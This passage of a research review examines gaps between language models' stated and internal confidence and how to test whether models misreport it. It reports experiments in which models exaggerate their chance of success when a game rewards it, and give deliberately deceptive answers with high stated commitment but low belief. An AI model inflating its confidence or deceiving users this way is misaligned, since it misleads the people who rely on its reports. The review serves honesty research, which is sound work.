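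The gap can also change during a conversation. *Not One Belief* (2026) followed Qwen2.5-7B over successive turns about the same trivia question. In 172 of one set of 200 conversations, the answer became more probable but stated confidence did not rise, and in 51 of those 172 it fell. The direction of these changes differed between models, but the mismatch between the two measures persisted.

### Gaps between wording and confidence

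Most users see hedges rather than percentages, so the gap in wording may matter more in practice. When Yona and colleagues gave five Gemini and GPT models ordinary factual questions, the models never hedged, even when their repeated answers disagreed. Their conditional faithfulness scores were between 0.52 and 0.57. Asking the models to hedge where appropriate raised the best score to 0.70, which Gemini Ultra reached on questions about obscure people and things. But even in the best cases, decisiveness correlated only weakly with confidence. In *MetaFaith*, Liu and colleagues found similar results with a larger set of models. Scores were around 0.5 or lower without special instructions, and asking for uncertainty raised them by up to 0.2.

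These scores depend on how people read hedges. Liu and Cohan instead judged phrases such as "I think" by how each model uses them, and measured how much their meaning changes across 11 datasets. They took GPT-5's average internal confidence when it used a phrase on one set of questions, and used it to predict the model's confidence when it used the same phrase on new questions. The error was 0.11 for new questions from the same dataset and 0.26 for questions from other datasets.

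Gemini 3.1 Pro looked much more stable, with errors of 0.08 and 0.12, but its average confidence hardly varied from phrase to phrase. The standard deviation across phrases was only 8% of the mean, compared with 16% for GPT-5 and 29% for Llama 3.1 8B. When all of a model's phrases go with about the same confidence, its errors on new questions will be small, but users won't learn much from the phrase it chooses.

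Most models ranked their phrases in a similar order across datasets. The rank correlation between datasets was 0.86 for Gemini 2.5 Flash and 0.88 for Qwen3-32B. But Liu and Cohan had counted the absence of a hedge as one of the phrases, and when they left it out, the correlations fell to 0.39 and 0.27. So these models could mostly distinguish plain statements from hedged ones, but their choice between hedges such as "probably" and "possibly" was much less informative.

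In reasoning models, stated confidence can fall below internal confidence. *Quantifying Faithful Confidence Expression* compared Llama 3.1 8B with a version trained on long reasoning traces, and scored the decisiveness of each reasoning step. On graduate-level questions, average decisiveness fell from 0.80 to 0.46, while the internal reading, which combines token probabilities using the hidden states, rose from 0.84 to 0.89. The mean gap between decisiveness and the internal reading went from about −0.04 to about −0.4, and the conditional score fell from 0.82 to 0.53. These hedges were in the reasoning, not the final answer, and phrases such as "let me check that" may help a model find errors even when it is confident.

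The result also depends on how internal confidence is measured. Averaged over models and tasks, the rank correlation between a whole trace's decisiveness and its internal confidence was 0.63 when confidence was measured from token probabilities, but only 0.10 when it was measured by sampling agreement. Wording directly affects token probabilities, so some of the higher correlation may come from wording rather than confidence in the claims.

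### Which models these results cover

| Study | Models | Internal reading |
|---|---|---|
| Zhang and colleagues | 30 open models, 3 to 14 billion parameters, plus the larger Mixtral 8x7B | Token confidence, semantic entropy |
| Ghosh and colleagues | 5 open models, 0.5 to 7 billion | Sampling agreement, probe |
| Karmakar and Chatterjee | 15 open models, 1 to 8 billion | Token confidence |
| Ferdous | 2 open models, about 2 billion | Token confidence |
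| Kumar and colleagues | 2 open models, 2.7 and 7 billion, and 4 from OpenAI up to GPT-4 | Token confidence |
| Ni and colleagues | 2 open models, 7 billion, and 2 versions of GPT-3.5 | Token confidence |
| Liu and Cohan | 13 models, from 0.6 billion to GPT-5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro | Sampling agreement |
| *Quantifying Faithful Confidence Expression* | 7 open models, 7 to 671 billion | Token probabilities, hidden states, sampling agreement |

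The evidence on stated numbers comes mostly from open models with fewer than 15 billion parameters. Studies of the largest models have mostly looked at wording instead. Newer models may differ. *Rethinking Verbalized Confidence for LLM-as-a-Judge* (2026) had several generations of GPT, Claude and Gemini models judge whether texts were faithful to their sources, and found that the judgements of models released after 2025 fit their stated confidence better. But this compares two parts of a model's output, so it doesn't measure the gap.

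*Frontier models need only one text* (2026) compared frontier models' stated confidence with their accuracy at naming the author of a text. Claude Fable 5.2 was right 27% of the time and stated 17.5% confidence on average. GPT-6.1 Sol was right 10.9% of the time and stated 13.9%, while DeepSeek V4.1 Flash was right about 5% of the time and stated 43%. The difference between stated confidence and accuracy equals the mean gap only if the internal reading matches accuracy on average, which these tests didn't measure. Claude's stated confidence might have been below its internal confidence, or both might have been too low.

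Two studies suggest that much stronger models also differ in how they use the confidence scale. In *EarthRecord* (2026), models answered questions about land change using satellite images. Gemini 3 Flash stated a confidence of at least 0.9 in 89% of its runs and was right in 85% of those. Claude Opus 5.5 stated confidence that high in only 2% of its runs and was right in all of those. Opus averaged 0.72 on its right answers, below Gemini's average of 0.90 on its wrong ones, yet Opus's stated confidence was better at separating right answers from wrong ones (AUROC 0.79 against 0.67). In *Which Answer Did the Seventeen-Year-Old Write?* (2026), six models guessed which of several answers a teenager had written. Their stated confidence predicted which model was answering much better than it predicted whether the answer was right. Using one threshold for a suspicious gap across all models would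 therefore flag some of them mainly because of how they use the scale.

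## Why a sincere report can differ from an internal reading

Calling a gap between stated and internal confidence a misreport assumes that a sincere model would state the same number as the internal reading. That depends on how models arrive at the number they state. If a model looked up how probable its answer had been, a stated 90% next to a token confidence of 50% would be suspicious. If it evaluates the answer in some other way, the two numbers can differ even when nothing has distorted the report.

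### How Gemma 3 arrives at a stated confidence

Kumaran and colleagues studied this mainly in Gemma 3 27B. They showed the model a trivia question with the short answer it had given earlier, then a line break, then a request to rate the answer with one of ten labels from "No chance" to "Almost certain". The prompt ended in a colon, and the model wrote its label next. The model might work out its confidence at the colon, after reading the request. Or it might work it out as soon as the answer ends, store the result in the hidden state at the line break, and retrieve it later.

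The line break helps to tell these apart because the model processes text from left to right, so its hidden state there can't depend on a request that comes afterwards. (The prompt does open by announcing an answer that the model gave before, which might itself prompt some evaluation.) The main experiments were:

1. Steering. They took the average hidden state for high-confidence answers, subtracted the average for low-confidence ones, and added or subtracted the difference while the model read the prompt. At the line break this raised or lowered stated confidence, most strongly in layers 21 to 25 of the model's 62. At the colon the effect peaked later, in layers 30 to 35. One token after the line break, it did nothing.

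2. Patching. They overwrote the tokens of high-confidence answers with averages from other questions, and stated confidence fell to the lowest label. Restoring the original hidden state at the line break, in a single layer, brought back part of the lost confidence. The recovery was largest at layer 25.

3. Swapping. They moved the line-break state from a low-confidence question into a high-confidence one, and stated confidence fell. The reverse swap raised it. Swaps between questions with similar confidence had no such directional effect, so the state seems to carry confidence and not just the content of the answer.

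4. Attention blocking. Attention is the mechanism through which a model uses earlier tokens when it processes a later one. Cutting the colon off from the question and answer changed only about 10% of ratings, the same as a control. Cutting it off from the line break also had little effect at first, but that prompt had more than a hundred tokens in between that could have relayed the information. With a much shorter prompt, this cut changed about 21% of ratings. Cutting the line break off from the answer changed about 20%, and did so in earlier layers.

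This is fairly strong evidence that Gemma evaluates its answer before anyone asks it to. There may be other routes besides the storage route, since patching restored only part of the confidence and blocking left most ratings unchanged. Kumaran and colleagues found the same general pattern with a 0-to-100 scale and with mathematics and multiple-choice questions. They also found it in Qwen2.5 7B and in most of their tests of Magistral Small, a reasoning model.

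They also asked what the hidden state stored at the line break contains. Six summaries of the answer's token probabilities together explained 10% of the variance in stated confidence, and the hidden state explained a further 38% at its best layer. The comparison favours the hidden state because it has thousands of numbers and there are only six summaries, but 10% is low regardless. Interventions at the token just before the answer, where the model computes the probabilities for the answer's first token, had no effect on stated confidence.

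Stated confidence seems to come from a separate evaluation of the answer, made once the answer is complete. A person can blurt out a name and then think that it sounds wrong. Similarly, a model might give a name a token confidence of 0.9 and then, with the whole answer in view, rate it at 50%. The gap would be −0.4, but the report could still be sincere. A sincere report could also produce a positive gap, if the model gave the first word a low probability but the finished answer fitted the question well.

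A separate evaluation isn't necessarily better. In these experiments, average token log-probability predicted correctness with an AUROC of 0.75, compared with 0.71 for stated confidence. People tend to think better of an option once they have chosen it, and Kumaran and colleagues cite evidence of a similar bias in language models. If that bias affects the evaluation itself, a model could sincerely report an inflated estimate.

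### Miao and Ungar's case for a readout failure

Miao and Ungar (2026) see the separation as a fault. In *Closing the Confidence-Faithfulness Gap in Large Language Models*, they argue that a model's hidden states contain a good estimate of its accuracy, but that the model doesn't use it when stating its confidence. If they are right, a gap between a correctness probe and stated confidence shows that the model has an estimate it isn't reporting, even if the omission isn't deliberate.

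Miao and Ungar studied models with 7 to 8 billion parameters from three families, using three kinds of prompt. In the first, they asked the model to solve a problem. In the second, they asked how likely it was to solve the problem and told it not to try. In the third, they asked for the rating and then the solution. They trained one linear probe on hidden states from the solving prompt to predict how often the model got each problem right over 50 attempts, and another on hidden states from the rating prompt to predict the stated number. Both worked reasonably well in Qwen2.5 7B, where the first explained up to 55% of the variance on new questions and the second up to 85%.

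The two probes' weights, however, were almost orthogonal. Their cosine similarity, which is 1 for identical directions and 0 for directions at right angles, stayed below 0.04 in every layer. Miao and Ungar also compared two simpler directions: the average difference between high- and low-confidence hidden states, and the average difference between high- and low-accuracy ones. The similarity between these directions reached +0.26 with the rating prompt and fell as low as −0.63 with the combined prompt.

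They call this reversal the "reasoning contamination effect" and suggest that the model mistakes the effort of solving a problem for confidence. That explanation is doubtful because the combined prompt asks for the rating first, and they say they used hidden states from the end of the prompt, before the model had begun to reason. The difference was in the request. Even so, the result is a reason to be careful about comparing confidence from a combined request with the output of a probe trained on a different request.

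#### Steering the report towards the probe

Miao and Ungar then used the probe to correct the stated number. To find a direction for stated confidence, they asked for ratings under 11 prompts, most of which pushed the model towards a particular level, for example by telling it to assume that it was probably wrong. For each question, they subtracted the average hidden state for ratings below 25% from the average for ratings above 75%, then averaged these differences over questions. Adding this direction to the hidden states at different strengths changed the stated number smoothly. On mathematics problems, Llama 3.1 8B's average stated confidence rose from 18% to 86% as they increased the strength from −0.75 to 0.75.

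To correct the stated confidence, the researchers first use a probe to predict the model's accuracy on a question, rescaling the probe's output using labelled validation questions. They then look up the steering strength that produces that number on average, and apply it while the model states its confidence.

| Model | Calibration error before steering | After steering |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.149 | 0.037 |
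| Mistral 7B | 0.351 | 0.033 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 0.360 | 0.107 |

This improvement is impressive, but it is weak evidence that the models had been failing to report something they knew. The method makes a model state whatever number the researcher chooses. Here that number came from a correctness probe, which can predict correctness even if the model has no estimate of its own. Establishing a readout failure would also require evidence that the model already had the estimate, for example that it used the estimate for something else.

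#### Orthogonal weights can give correlated readings

The near-zero cosine doesn't settle the matter either, because it compares the probes' weights and not their outputs. Let w₁ and w₂ be the two lists of weights, and let Σ be the covariance matrix of the hidden states, which records how their numbers vary together across questions. The cosine similarity of the weights is

w₁ᵀw₂ / (|w₁| |w₂|)

and the correlation between the two readings is

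w₁ᵀΣw₂ / √(w₁ᵀΣw₁ × w₂ᵀΣw₂)

The cosine between two probes' weights equals the correlation between their readings for every pair of probes only if all the numbers in the hidden state have the same variance and are uncorrelated. Suppose a hidden state has two numbers, each with variance 1, and their correlation is 0.8. One probe reads only the first number, so w₁ = (1, 0), and the other reads only the second, so w₂ = (0, 1). The cosine between the weights is 0, but the correlation between the readings is 0.8.

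Miao and Ungar address a version of this objection in an appendix by finding ten directions for each quantity instead of one, but some of their tests have the same weakness. They measure the angles between the two sets of directions, which again compares only weights. They also delete the accuracy directions and find that a probe for stated confidence keeps at least 96% of its fit, but in the two-number example, deleting the first number would also leave the second unchanged.

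Miao and Ungar's other tests are better. The most closely matched combinations of the two sets of directions had a correlation of at most 0.40 in any layer, and the directions for accuracy explained less than 6% of the variance in stated confidence. So the two quantities seem only weakly related in these models, as they conclude. This is compatible with either a readout failure or a separate evaluation that happens to be inaccurate.

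### Components that push the number up

A third possibility is that something raises the stated confidence by default. In *Wired for Overconfidence*, Zhao, He and colleagues (2026) looked for the parts of a model that cause high confidence in wrong answers. They had two instruction-tuned models, Qwen2.5 3B and Llama 3.2 3B, answer questions and then rate their confidence in each answer from 0 to 99. They measured confidence as the average raw score the model gave to high numbers such as 85 and 90, minus the average for low numbers such as 10 and 20.

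The researchers replaced each wrong answer with the correct one and measured the change in the model's confidence. They kept the cases where confidence fell sharply, and traced which connections inside the model accounted for the drop. Removing the 3,000 most important of more than 500,000 connections eliminated 74% to 79% of the preference for high numbers. The most important components were mainly in the middle and late layers. They were largely the same for different sets of questions, and overlapped little with the components involved in retrieving the answer.

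Zhao and colleagues conclude that these components respond to the answer the model has committed to, mostly regardless of whether it is correct. In a control on Qwen2.5 3B, the confidence measure fell by 8.5 when they substituted the correct answer, 7.7 when they substituted a plausible wrong one, and 8.7 when they substituted an unrelated one of similar length.

The choice of cases limits what this control can show. Zhao and colleagues selected questions on which the model preferred its own wrong answer to the correct one. A sincerely mistaken model would doubt the correct answer as much as any other alternative, so confidence would fall by a similar amount for each even if nothing had inflated the number. When they traced the cases in which the correct answer raised confidence, none of the top ten components were the same as in the selected cases.

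Steering the top ten components reduced Llama's calibration error on PopQA, a set of factual questions, from 0.570 to 0.020. But Llama's stated confidence was far too high before steering, so almost anything that lowered it would have reduced the error. Platt scaling, which adjusts the stated confidence with a formula fitted to labelled answers, reduced the error to 0.008 in a similar test. The steering result still shows that these components help control how high the stated confidence is.

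If they do add a boost to a lower estimate, the gap between that estimate and the stated confidence is an unintended misreport. Zhao and colleagues did not measure the model's estimate separately, so their results can't show whether this happens.

### Which confidence a model acts on

If a model has several internal quantities that resemble confidence, its behaviour might show which one it relies on. The most natural behaviour to examine is abstention, where the model can decline to answer when it isn't sure.

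*Causal Evidence that Language Models use Confidence to Drive Behavior* gave four models multiple-choice questions, then the same questions with an added option to abstain. Calibrated token confidence in the first round strongly predicted abstention in the second. For GPT-4o, confidence had about ten times the effect of the question's difficulty or wording. GPT-4o was equally likely to answer or abstain when its calibrated confidence was about 77%.

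In the same study, steering Gemma 3 27B moved its abstention rate from 66.5% to 7.0%. This is weaker evidence about confidence than it seems, because the researchers found the steering direction by sorting questions by how much more probable the best answer was than the option to abstain. Such a direction would probably change abstention even if it represented a general willingness to answer rather than confidence.

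In all four models, stated confidence improved predictions of when the model would abstain, even though it was worse than token confidence at separating right from wrong answers. The models therefore seem to act on something that neither measure fully captures.

*Reported Confidence in LLMs Tracks Commitment More Than Correctness* uses AUROC to measure how well each confidence score predicts whether the model will stand by its answer, and how well it predicts whether the answer is right. It then subtracts the second AUROC from the first, so a positive difference means the score predicts commitment better than correctness. Over eight combinations of model and question set, the median difference was +0.13 for confidence labels and +0.02 for calibrated token confidence. In four reasoning models, the difference for stated confidence was positive in 15 of 16 combinations, with a median of +0.16.

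If a model stands by its answer whenever its confidence is above some threshold, its stated confidence will predict that decision better than it predicts correctness, even if it is only a noisy estimate of correctness. To account for this possibility, the paper removes the part of stated confidence that token confidence explains. The remainder still predicted the decision, with a median AUROC of 0.64, but its median AUROC for correctness was 0.49, about the same as guessing.

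The hidden states fit this pattern. Just after Gemma 4 31B had answered, and before it had read anything about abstaining, a probe could predict whether it would later abstain with an AUROC of 0.94. The best AUROC for predicting whether the answer was correct was about 0.66. Steering along the direction for stated confidence, after removing the part shared with token confidence, also changed how often the model abstained.

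Even if stated confidence tracks a model's readiness to commit to an answer, a sincere but mistaken estimate would produce much the same pattern. A model that puts 95% on a false answer will state 95% and stand by the answer. The paper accepts that an estimate can count as confidence without being accurate. If anything, the link between stated confidence and later behavior is mild evidence of sincerity, because a model that exaggerated only in its reports would act less confidently than it reported. The evidence is only mild because the same training could have made the model both sound confident and stand by its answers.

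Other decisions fit a model's confidence less well. Pal, Kitanovski and colleagues (2025), in *Knowing What You Know Is Not Enough*, first elicited confidence from seven models and then had them act in three settings:

- Betting on questions from the forecasting site Metaculus. No model picked the side that its own confidence favoured at the given odds more than 79% of the time, and several GPT results were below half.
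- Deciding whether to use a search tool that they were told was reliable. The models tended to search more when their confidence was low, but the relationship was usually moderate and in some cases close to zero.
- Responding to a user who said that their answer was wrong. They defended confident answers somewhat more often, with large differences between models.

The betting result may partly reflect confusion about odds. A model that thinks an event is 70% likely should bet against it at a market price of 90%, but it might bet on the event because that is the more likely outcome. Most of the models bet sensibly on a fair coin, but that test wouldn't reveal this mistake because neither side is more likely. Pal and colleagues also found inconsistency when they measured confidence from token probabilities, so the problem isn't limited to stated confidence. A single action that contradicts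 the stated number is therefore weak evidence that the number was insincere.

### Four measures in one conversation

Internal readings can also change when a user sends another message, even one with no new information. *Not One Belief* tested this by putting 200 trivia questions to Qwen2.5 7B and following each answer with one of several fixed replies. The paper measured stated confidence, token confidence (the geometric mean), P(True), and the output of a probe. The researcher trained the probe to predict whether first answers were correct and did not retrain it for later turns.

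| User's second message | Change in stated confidence | Token confidence | Probe | P(True) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Asks again | −0.10 | +0.14 | +0.15 | +0.01 |
| Agrees | −0.10 | +0.14 | +0.15 | 0.00 |
| Objects and gives a wrong answer | −0.17 | +0.02 | −0.03 | −0.26 |
| Objects and gives the correct answer | −0.15 | +0.09 | +0.17 | 0.00 |

When the user only asked again, accuracy fell slightly, from 59.5% to 57%, but the average gap between stated confidence and the internal reading fell by 0.24 for token confidence, 0.25 for the probe and 0.11 for P(True). A researcher could draw quite different conclusions about the model's honesty depending on which turn and which internal reading they used.

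The study suggests that each measure responds to something different. Stated confidence fell as the conversation got longer. Token confidence rose because the model repeated itself more fluently. P(True) mostly responded to contradiction. When the model replaced a correct answer with the user's wrong one, P(True) fell by 0.85 on average, so the model apparently gave the user's answer while rating it as false.

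Most surprisingly, the probe's output rose by 0.38 on 81 questions that the model got wrong both before and after the user asked again. It also rose when the model adopted a correct answer from the user, and fell when the user talked the model out of one. The researcher interprets this as the probe tracking the answer the model keeps, not whether that answer is true. But when the researcher continued these conversations and let the model abstain, it did so on 94% of the questions it had got wrong both times, compared with 62% of those it had got right both times. The model's behaviour therefore expressed more doubt about the errors, even though the probe's output for them had risen.

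Part of the rise has a duller explanation. The probe had separated its own training answers perfectly, so it would have scored the wrong ones near 0. Almost any change in the hidden states could then only raise those scores. The study checked this by scoring only questions that the probe had not seen in training:

| Model | Probe's change on persistent errors, user asks again | User agrees |
|---|---|---|
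| Qwen2.5 7B | +0.32 | +0.32 |
| Llama 3 8B | +0.20 | +0.12 |
| Qwen2 7B | +0.07 | +0.02 |
| Qwen2.5 14B | −0.10 | +0.12 |

The intervals for Qwen2 7B included zero, and the changes for Mistral 7B and Phi-4 turned negative, so the result holds clearly for one model, with some support from Llama. Before this check, the rise had appeared in all 24 combinations of model and question set, which made it look far more general than it was.

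The finding was also exploratory. The study had preregistered two predictions. The first was that misleading persuasion would raise stated confidence but not the probe's output. Stated confidence fell instead. The second was that the probe would predict correctness after persuasion better than stated confidence would. Its advantage was 0.06, which could have been chance. The consistent fall in stated confidence also occurred only in Qwen2.5 7B, while Phi-4's stated confidence rose after all four messages.

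The measures also disagreed in other models. For Qwen2.5 7B, the probe's AUROC for correctness on unseen questions fell from 0.85 on first answers to 0.65 after the user had argued for a wrong answer, while P(True)'s AUROC stayed at about 0.86. Researchers who test honesty in conversation should therefore check a probe on labelled answers from the same kind of turn as the ones they are testing.

### Innocent causes and how to recognise them

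Several of these explanations can apply to the same gap, and testing some of them requires access to the model's weights. The following observations would help identify which ones apply.

| Possible cause | Observation that would point to it |
|---|---|
| The reading reflects the choice of wording, or a question with many right answers | The gap shrinks when the researcher pools answers with the same meaning and uses questions with a single right answer |
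| The reading comes from a different prompt, turn or stage of reasoning | The gap shrinks when both numbers come from the same context |
| The model evaluates the answer separately after giving it | The hidden state after the answer predicts the stated number much better than token probabilities do, and altering that state moves the number |
| The evaluation favours answers the model has already chosen | The model rates the same answer lower when the prompt attributes it to someone else |
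| The probe combines clues that the model doesn't use | A classifier that sees only the question gives similar estimates, or altering the clues in the hidden states changes neither the stated number nor the model's decisions |
| The model uses only part of the confidence scale | Stated confidence rises steadily with the reading, and the gap changes with the response format |
| The stated number expresses readiness to stand by the answer | Among answers with similar token confidence, it predicts whether the model will later abstain |
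| The model has an estimate but can't put it into the number | The model uses the estimate in other decisions, and the gap persists when the prompt rewards accurate reports |

The last cause, an inability to report the internal estimate, is the hardest to tell from a misreport, since in both cases the model has an estimate that it doesn't state. But all of these causes should affect the stated confidence whether or not the model has a reason to exaggerate, so they can't easily explain a gap that appears only when it has one.

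## Testing the check on models that have a reason to misreport

A single measurement of a gap between a model's internal and stated confidence is weak evidence of misreporting, because the gap may have another cause. A better test is to give the model a reason to exaggerate its confidence and measure how both values change.

### Comparing changes instead of levels

The researcher asks the same question under two conditions. In the plain condition, nothing depends on the model's stated confidence. In the motive condition, the model gains something by sounding sure, such as winning work. Let s₀ and c₀ be the stated confidence and the internal reading in the plain condition, and s₁ and c₁ the same two numbers in the motive condition. The unexplained change in the report is:

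D = (s₁ − s₀) − (c₁ − c₀)

Suppose stated confidence rises from 0.60 to 0.90 while the internal reading rises from 0.55 to 0.56. Stated confidence rose by 0.30 and the internal reading by 0.01, so D is the difference, 0.29. The gap between the two also grew by 0.29, from 0.05 to 0.34. A researcher who tested only the motive condition would see the gap of 0.34 but wouldn't know how much of it was normal for that model.

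The subtraction removes any innocent cause that adds the same amount in both conditions. It works less well when a model's stated confidence normally covers a narrow range. If that range is 0.86 to 0.98, D will be small even if the model raises its stated confidence from the bottom to the top. Questions on which the model states moderate confidence are therefore better tests.

If the model gets new evidence, both numbers should move and D should stay near zero. In Sarfati and colleagues' forecasting experiments, the probe's output and the stated probability usually moved in the same direction when the news articles changed.

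*From Hallucination to Scheming* (Shi, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) calls comparing behaviour under different incentives "incentive-sensitive evaluation" and lists it as one of four ways to detect strategic deception, in which it includes feigned confidence and concealed doubt. Ren and colleagues' MASK benchmark already makes this comparison for factual claims, using pressured and neutral prompts. But MASK tests which claim a model believes, not how sure it is, and it compares only the model's own statements. Subtracting the change in an internal confidence reading from the change in stated confidence adds a measure that doesn't depend on what the model says about itself.

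Several details affect whether D means anything:

- The plain condition needs filler text. As Zhang and colleagues found, even nonsense before a question can raise stated confidence. A motive also adds text, so the plain prompt should contain a passage of similar length and tone that gives no reason to exaggerate. The request for a number seems less of a problem. When Zhang and colleagues removed it, none of their measures changed significantly for instruction-tuned models.

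- The motive should usually come after the answer. If it comes before, the model may give a different answer, and the two stated numbers will then be about different things. If it comes after, the token confidence of the answer is already fixed. D is then just the change in stated confidence. To find out whether the motive also changed the model's assessment of its answer, the researcher needs a later reading, such as P(True) or a probe just before the number.

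- Averages can hide movement. *BeliefScope* (2026), which separates shifts caused by evidence from shifts caused by pressure, points out that a model can react strongly to pressure and still have a small or negative average shift, if it moves away from what the user wants. It is worth reporting the average size of D regardless of direction as well.

- The model has to respond to the motive. Wang, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Are LLM Decisions Faithful to Verbal Confidence?*, varied the penalty for wrong answers and found that the stated confidence of several frontier models didn't respond. This is what an honest model should do, since a penalty doesn't change the chance of being right. But the models also almost never abstained, even when extreme penalties made frequent abstention the best policy. They may simply have ignored the penalty, in which case the steady numbers are no evidence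 of honesty.

A large positive D shows that the motive raised the report more than it raised the reading. It doesn't show that the model planned to mislead anyone. Shi and colleagues call behavior strategic deception only if the system pursues an objective, represents that misleading the recipient would advance it, and chooses its output for that reason. A model that had merely learned to sound surer in sales pitches could have the same D, and it would still be misreporting its confidence.

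### A game in which exaggeration pays

The delegation game of Arghal and colleagues gives the clearest demonstration of misreported confidence. A user has a task worth 1 to her if it succeeds. She can do it herself, which always works but takes effort worth 0.50, or she can pay an AI agent 0.10 to try. Some tasks are easy for the agent (an 85% chance of success) and others are hard (15%). The agent knows which kind it faces and reports one of the two probabilities. Delegating an easy task earns the user 0.75 on average and delegating a hard one earns 0.05, compared with 0.50 for doing it herself, so she wants to delegate only the easy tasks. The agent gets its fee whether or not it succeeds, so it benefits when she delegates hard tasks too.

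Only concern for its reputation keeps the agent from misreporting. The user doesn't know whether the agent is honest or strategic, or how often its tasks are easy. She learns about both over two rounds from its reports and its results, but she sees a result only when she delegates.

#### Why honest reporting is not an equilibrium

In an equilibrium, the user correctly expects what the agent does, and the agent has no better option given what she expects. Suppose she expects every agent to be honest. She then takes a report of 85% as proof that the task was easy, and if the agent fails, she assumes this was one of the 15% of easy tasks that go wrong. A strategic agent would therefore report 85% on a hard task, because it could collect the fee and lose no trust if it failed. Her expectation would then be wrong, so honesty by every agent is not an equilibrium.

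How much the agent exaggerates depends on how much it would lose by failing. Let δ be the weight it puts on the current fee and 1 − δ the weight on the next one. If a single failure would end the user's trust, exaggerating on a hard task gains 0.10δ now, with an 85% chance of losing 0.10(1 − δ) later. The gain exceeds the expected loss if δ > 0.85(1 − δ), or δ above about 0.46, and the agent then exaggerates on every hard task. Below that, it exaggerates on some. If its reputation is good enough to survive a failure, it exaggerates on every hard task whatever δ is. Arghal and colleagues also find equilibria in which the agent sometimes understates its confidence, but only if the user thinks fewer than half of agents are honest.

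#### The language model's reports

Arghal and colleagues gave the agent's role to GPT-OSS-120B, an open reasoning model from OpenAI. They used 100 combinations of δ and the user's beliefs about the agent, and showed the model each kind of task 20 times per combination. The prompt included the true chance of success. The model reported 85% on 98% of the easy tasks and on 56% of the hard ones.

The model exaggerated less than the theory predicts. In the combinations where the only equilibrium was to exaggerate on every hard task, the model did so on 72% of them. One reason seems to be that it underestimated the user's trust. When she was certain to accept a report of 85%, it estimated the chance that she would accept at 68% on average.

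The prompt contributed heavily to this exaggeration by telling the model that it was a strategic agent, that a strategic agent's signal need not match the truth, and that it should maximise its payoff. Because the model was playing an assigned role, the experiment provides little evidence of how often it would exaggerate unprompted. The result also varied with the prompt's exact wording. Across five versions, the share of hard tasks on which the model reported 85% ranged from 56% to 86%, and the headline figure is the 56%.

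Supplying the true probability rules out most innocent explanations for the misreport. If the model accepted the number in the prompt, it can't have been reporting a sincere but different estimate. But supplying the number also makes the experiment useless for testing an internal reading, because a probe that recovered 15% from the hidden states might only be detecting the number from the prompt. The experiment therefore shows that models misreport confidence when they have an incentive to, but it doesn't show whether a probe would detect the misreporting.

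Arghal and colleagues also calculate that a user who believed the reports would lose 68% of what she could have gained from an honest agent. If she knew how often the agent exaggerates, she would recover less than a third of that loss, because she still couldn't tell which high reports were true. At the measured rates, tasks reported at 85% would succeed 76% of the time if four in five tasks were easy, but 36% of the time if only one in five were easy.

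#### The same game with real questions

In a second experiment, the model had to estimate its own chance of success. Arghal and colleagues asked it 478 multiple-choice mathematics questions, both plainly and inside the game, and collected 1,088 pairs of replies.

| | Asked plainly | Asked in the game |
|---|---|---|
| Mean stated confidence | 0.822 | 0.858 |
| Accuracy | 0.726 | 0.665 |
| Stated confidence minus accuracy | 0.096 | 0.192 |
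| Mean stated confidence when right, minus when wrong | 0.285 | 0.139 |

This is nearly the paired design, but it lacks an internal reading, and the answers changed. Overconfidence doubled, mostly because accuracy fell, and Arghal and colleagues couldn't explain the drop in accuracy. If the model's internal confidence stayed constant, D would be about 0.04, and if it fell as much as accuracy did, about 0.10. If the game made the model surer of its answers, D could be zero.

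The model also reported round numbers more often in the game, where 94% of its reports were multiples of 0.1 and 56% were exactly 1.0. Only 10% of its plain reports were multiples of 0.1. Rounding may therefore explain some of the rise, though rounding to 1.0 so often is itself suspicious.

The effect looks larger on questions where the model had stated a confidence below 0.6 when asked plainly. In the game, it stated at least 0.6 on 65% of these. But some of the first numbers were low partly by chance and would have risen if the researchers had simply asked again. They could have measured this with a second plain request.

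### Belief and commitment in deceptive answers

A person who lies can firmly defend a claim they think is false. *Confidently Deceptive* (Asad, Obadinma and colleagues, 2026) tested whether language models do the same. After each answer, the model stated its confidence as two ratings on ten-point scales. Belief was how likely the answer was to be factually correct, and commitment was how firmly the model could defend it if challenged.

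The test used three open models, Qwen3-32B, GPT-OSS-20B and GLM-4.7-Flash, and three sets of prompts: 100 ethical dilemmas from ThoughtCrime, 300 scenarios from DeceptionBench with conflicting motives or outside pressure, and 334 items from MASK. Only some of the instructions asked for a false answer. GPT-5 Nano read the reasoning and the answer, with the ratings removed, and flagged responses that tried to mislead someone. Its flags agreed well with human annotators' labels but matched Gemini 3.8 Flash's on only 70% of a sample of 600 responses, so the labels are somewhat uncertain.

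When instructed to give false answers, the models reported an average belief in them of only 0.05 to 0.12, but considerably higher commitment. A further instruction to express maximum certainty raised Qwen's commitment on the ethical dilemmas from 0.44 to 0.85, while its belief stayed below 0.1. Belief may have stayed low partly because of how the output fields were labelled, and not only because the model resisted the pressure. The instruction asked for the highest "confidence" category that the model could justify. The commitment field was called "Confidence" and the belief field "Truth Confidence", so the model may have applied the instruction only to commitment.

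The results without any request for falsehood are more relevant to ordinary use. DeceptionBench and MASK still produced deceptive answers, because their scenarios give the model a reason to mislead. These are the average ratings with a neutral instruction:

| Model and benchmark | Belief, flagged | Commitment, flagged | Belief, not flagged | Commitment, not flagged |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen, DeceptionBench | 0.35 | 0.56 | 0.81 | 0.74 |
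| Qwen, MASK | 0.26 | 0.46 | 0.71 | 0.63 |
| GLM, DeceptionBench | 0.58 | 0.61 | 0.80 | 0.63 |
| GLM, MASK | 0.26 | 0.57 | 0.75 | 0.64 |

Commitment exceeded belief for deceptive answers and fell below it for other answers. DeepSeek R1 showed the same pattern, though only barely on DeceptionBench. GPT-OSS and DeepSeek V4.1 Flash produced too few usable deceptive answers to test for this pattern.

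Commitment probably matters more to readers. Annotators compared pairs of deceptive answers without seeing the ratings, and in 37 of 47 comparisons they said the answer with higher commitment was more likely to influence them. Training can also raise commitment separately from belief. Asad and colleagues trained Qwen on about 22,000 examples of unethical choices, which contained no confidence ratings. With the neutral instruction, its commitment rose by about 0.10 on both DeceptionBench and MASK, but its average belief hardly changed. A single question about confidence could therefore measure a mixture of the two, so an honesty test should ask explicitly how likely the answer is to be true.

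#### Rating the answer in a new conversation

To test whether low belief merely reflected the instruction to be wrong, Asad and colleagues gave each model its answer again in a new conversation, with the original question but without the instruction, the reasoning or the earlier ratings. On the ethical dilemmas, Qwen and GPT-OSS still gave their deliberately false answers a belief of about 0.05. For deceptive answers that nobody had requested, Qwen and GLM's average belief ranged from 0.16 to 0.56, compared with 0.77 to 0.81 for unflagged answers.

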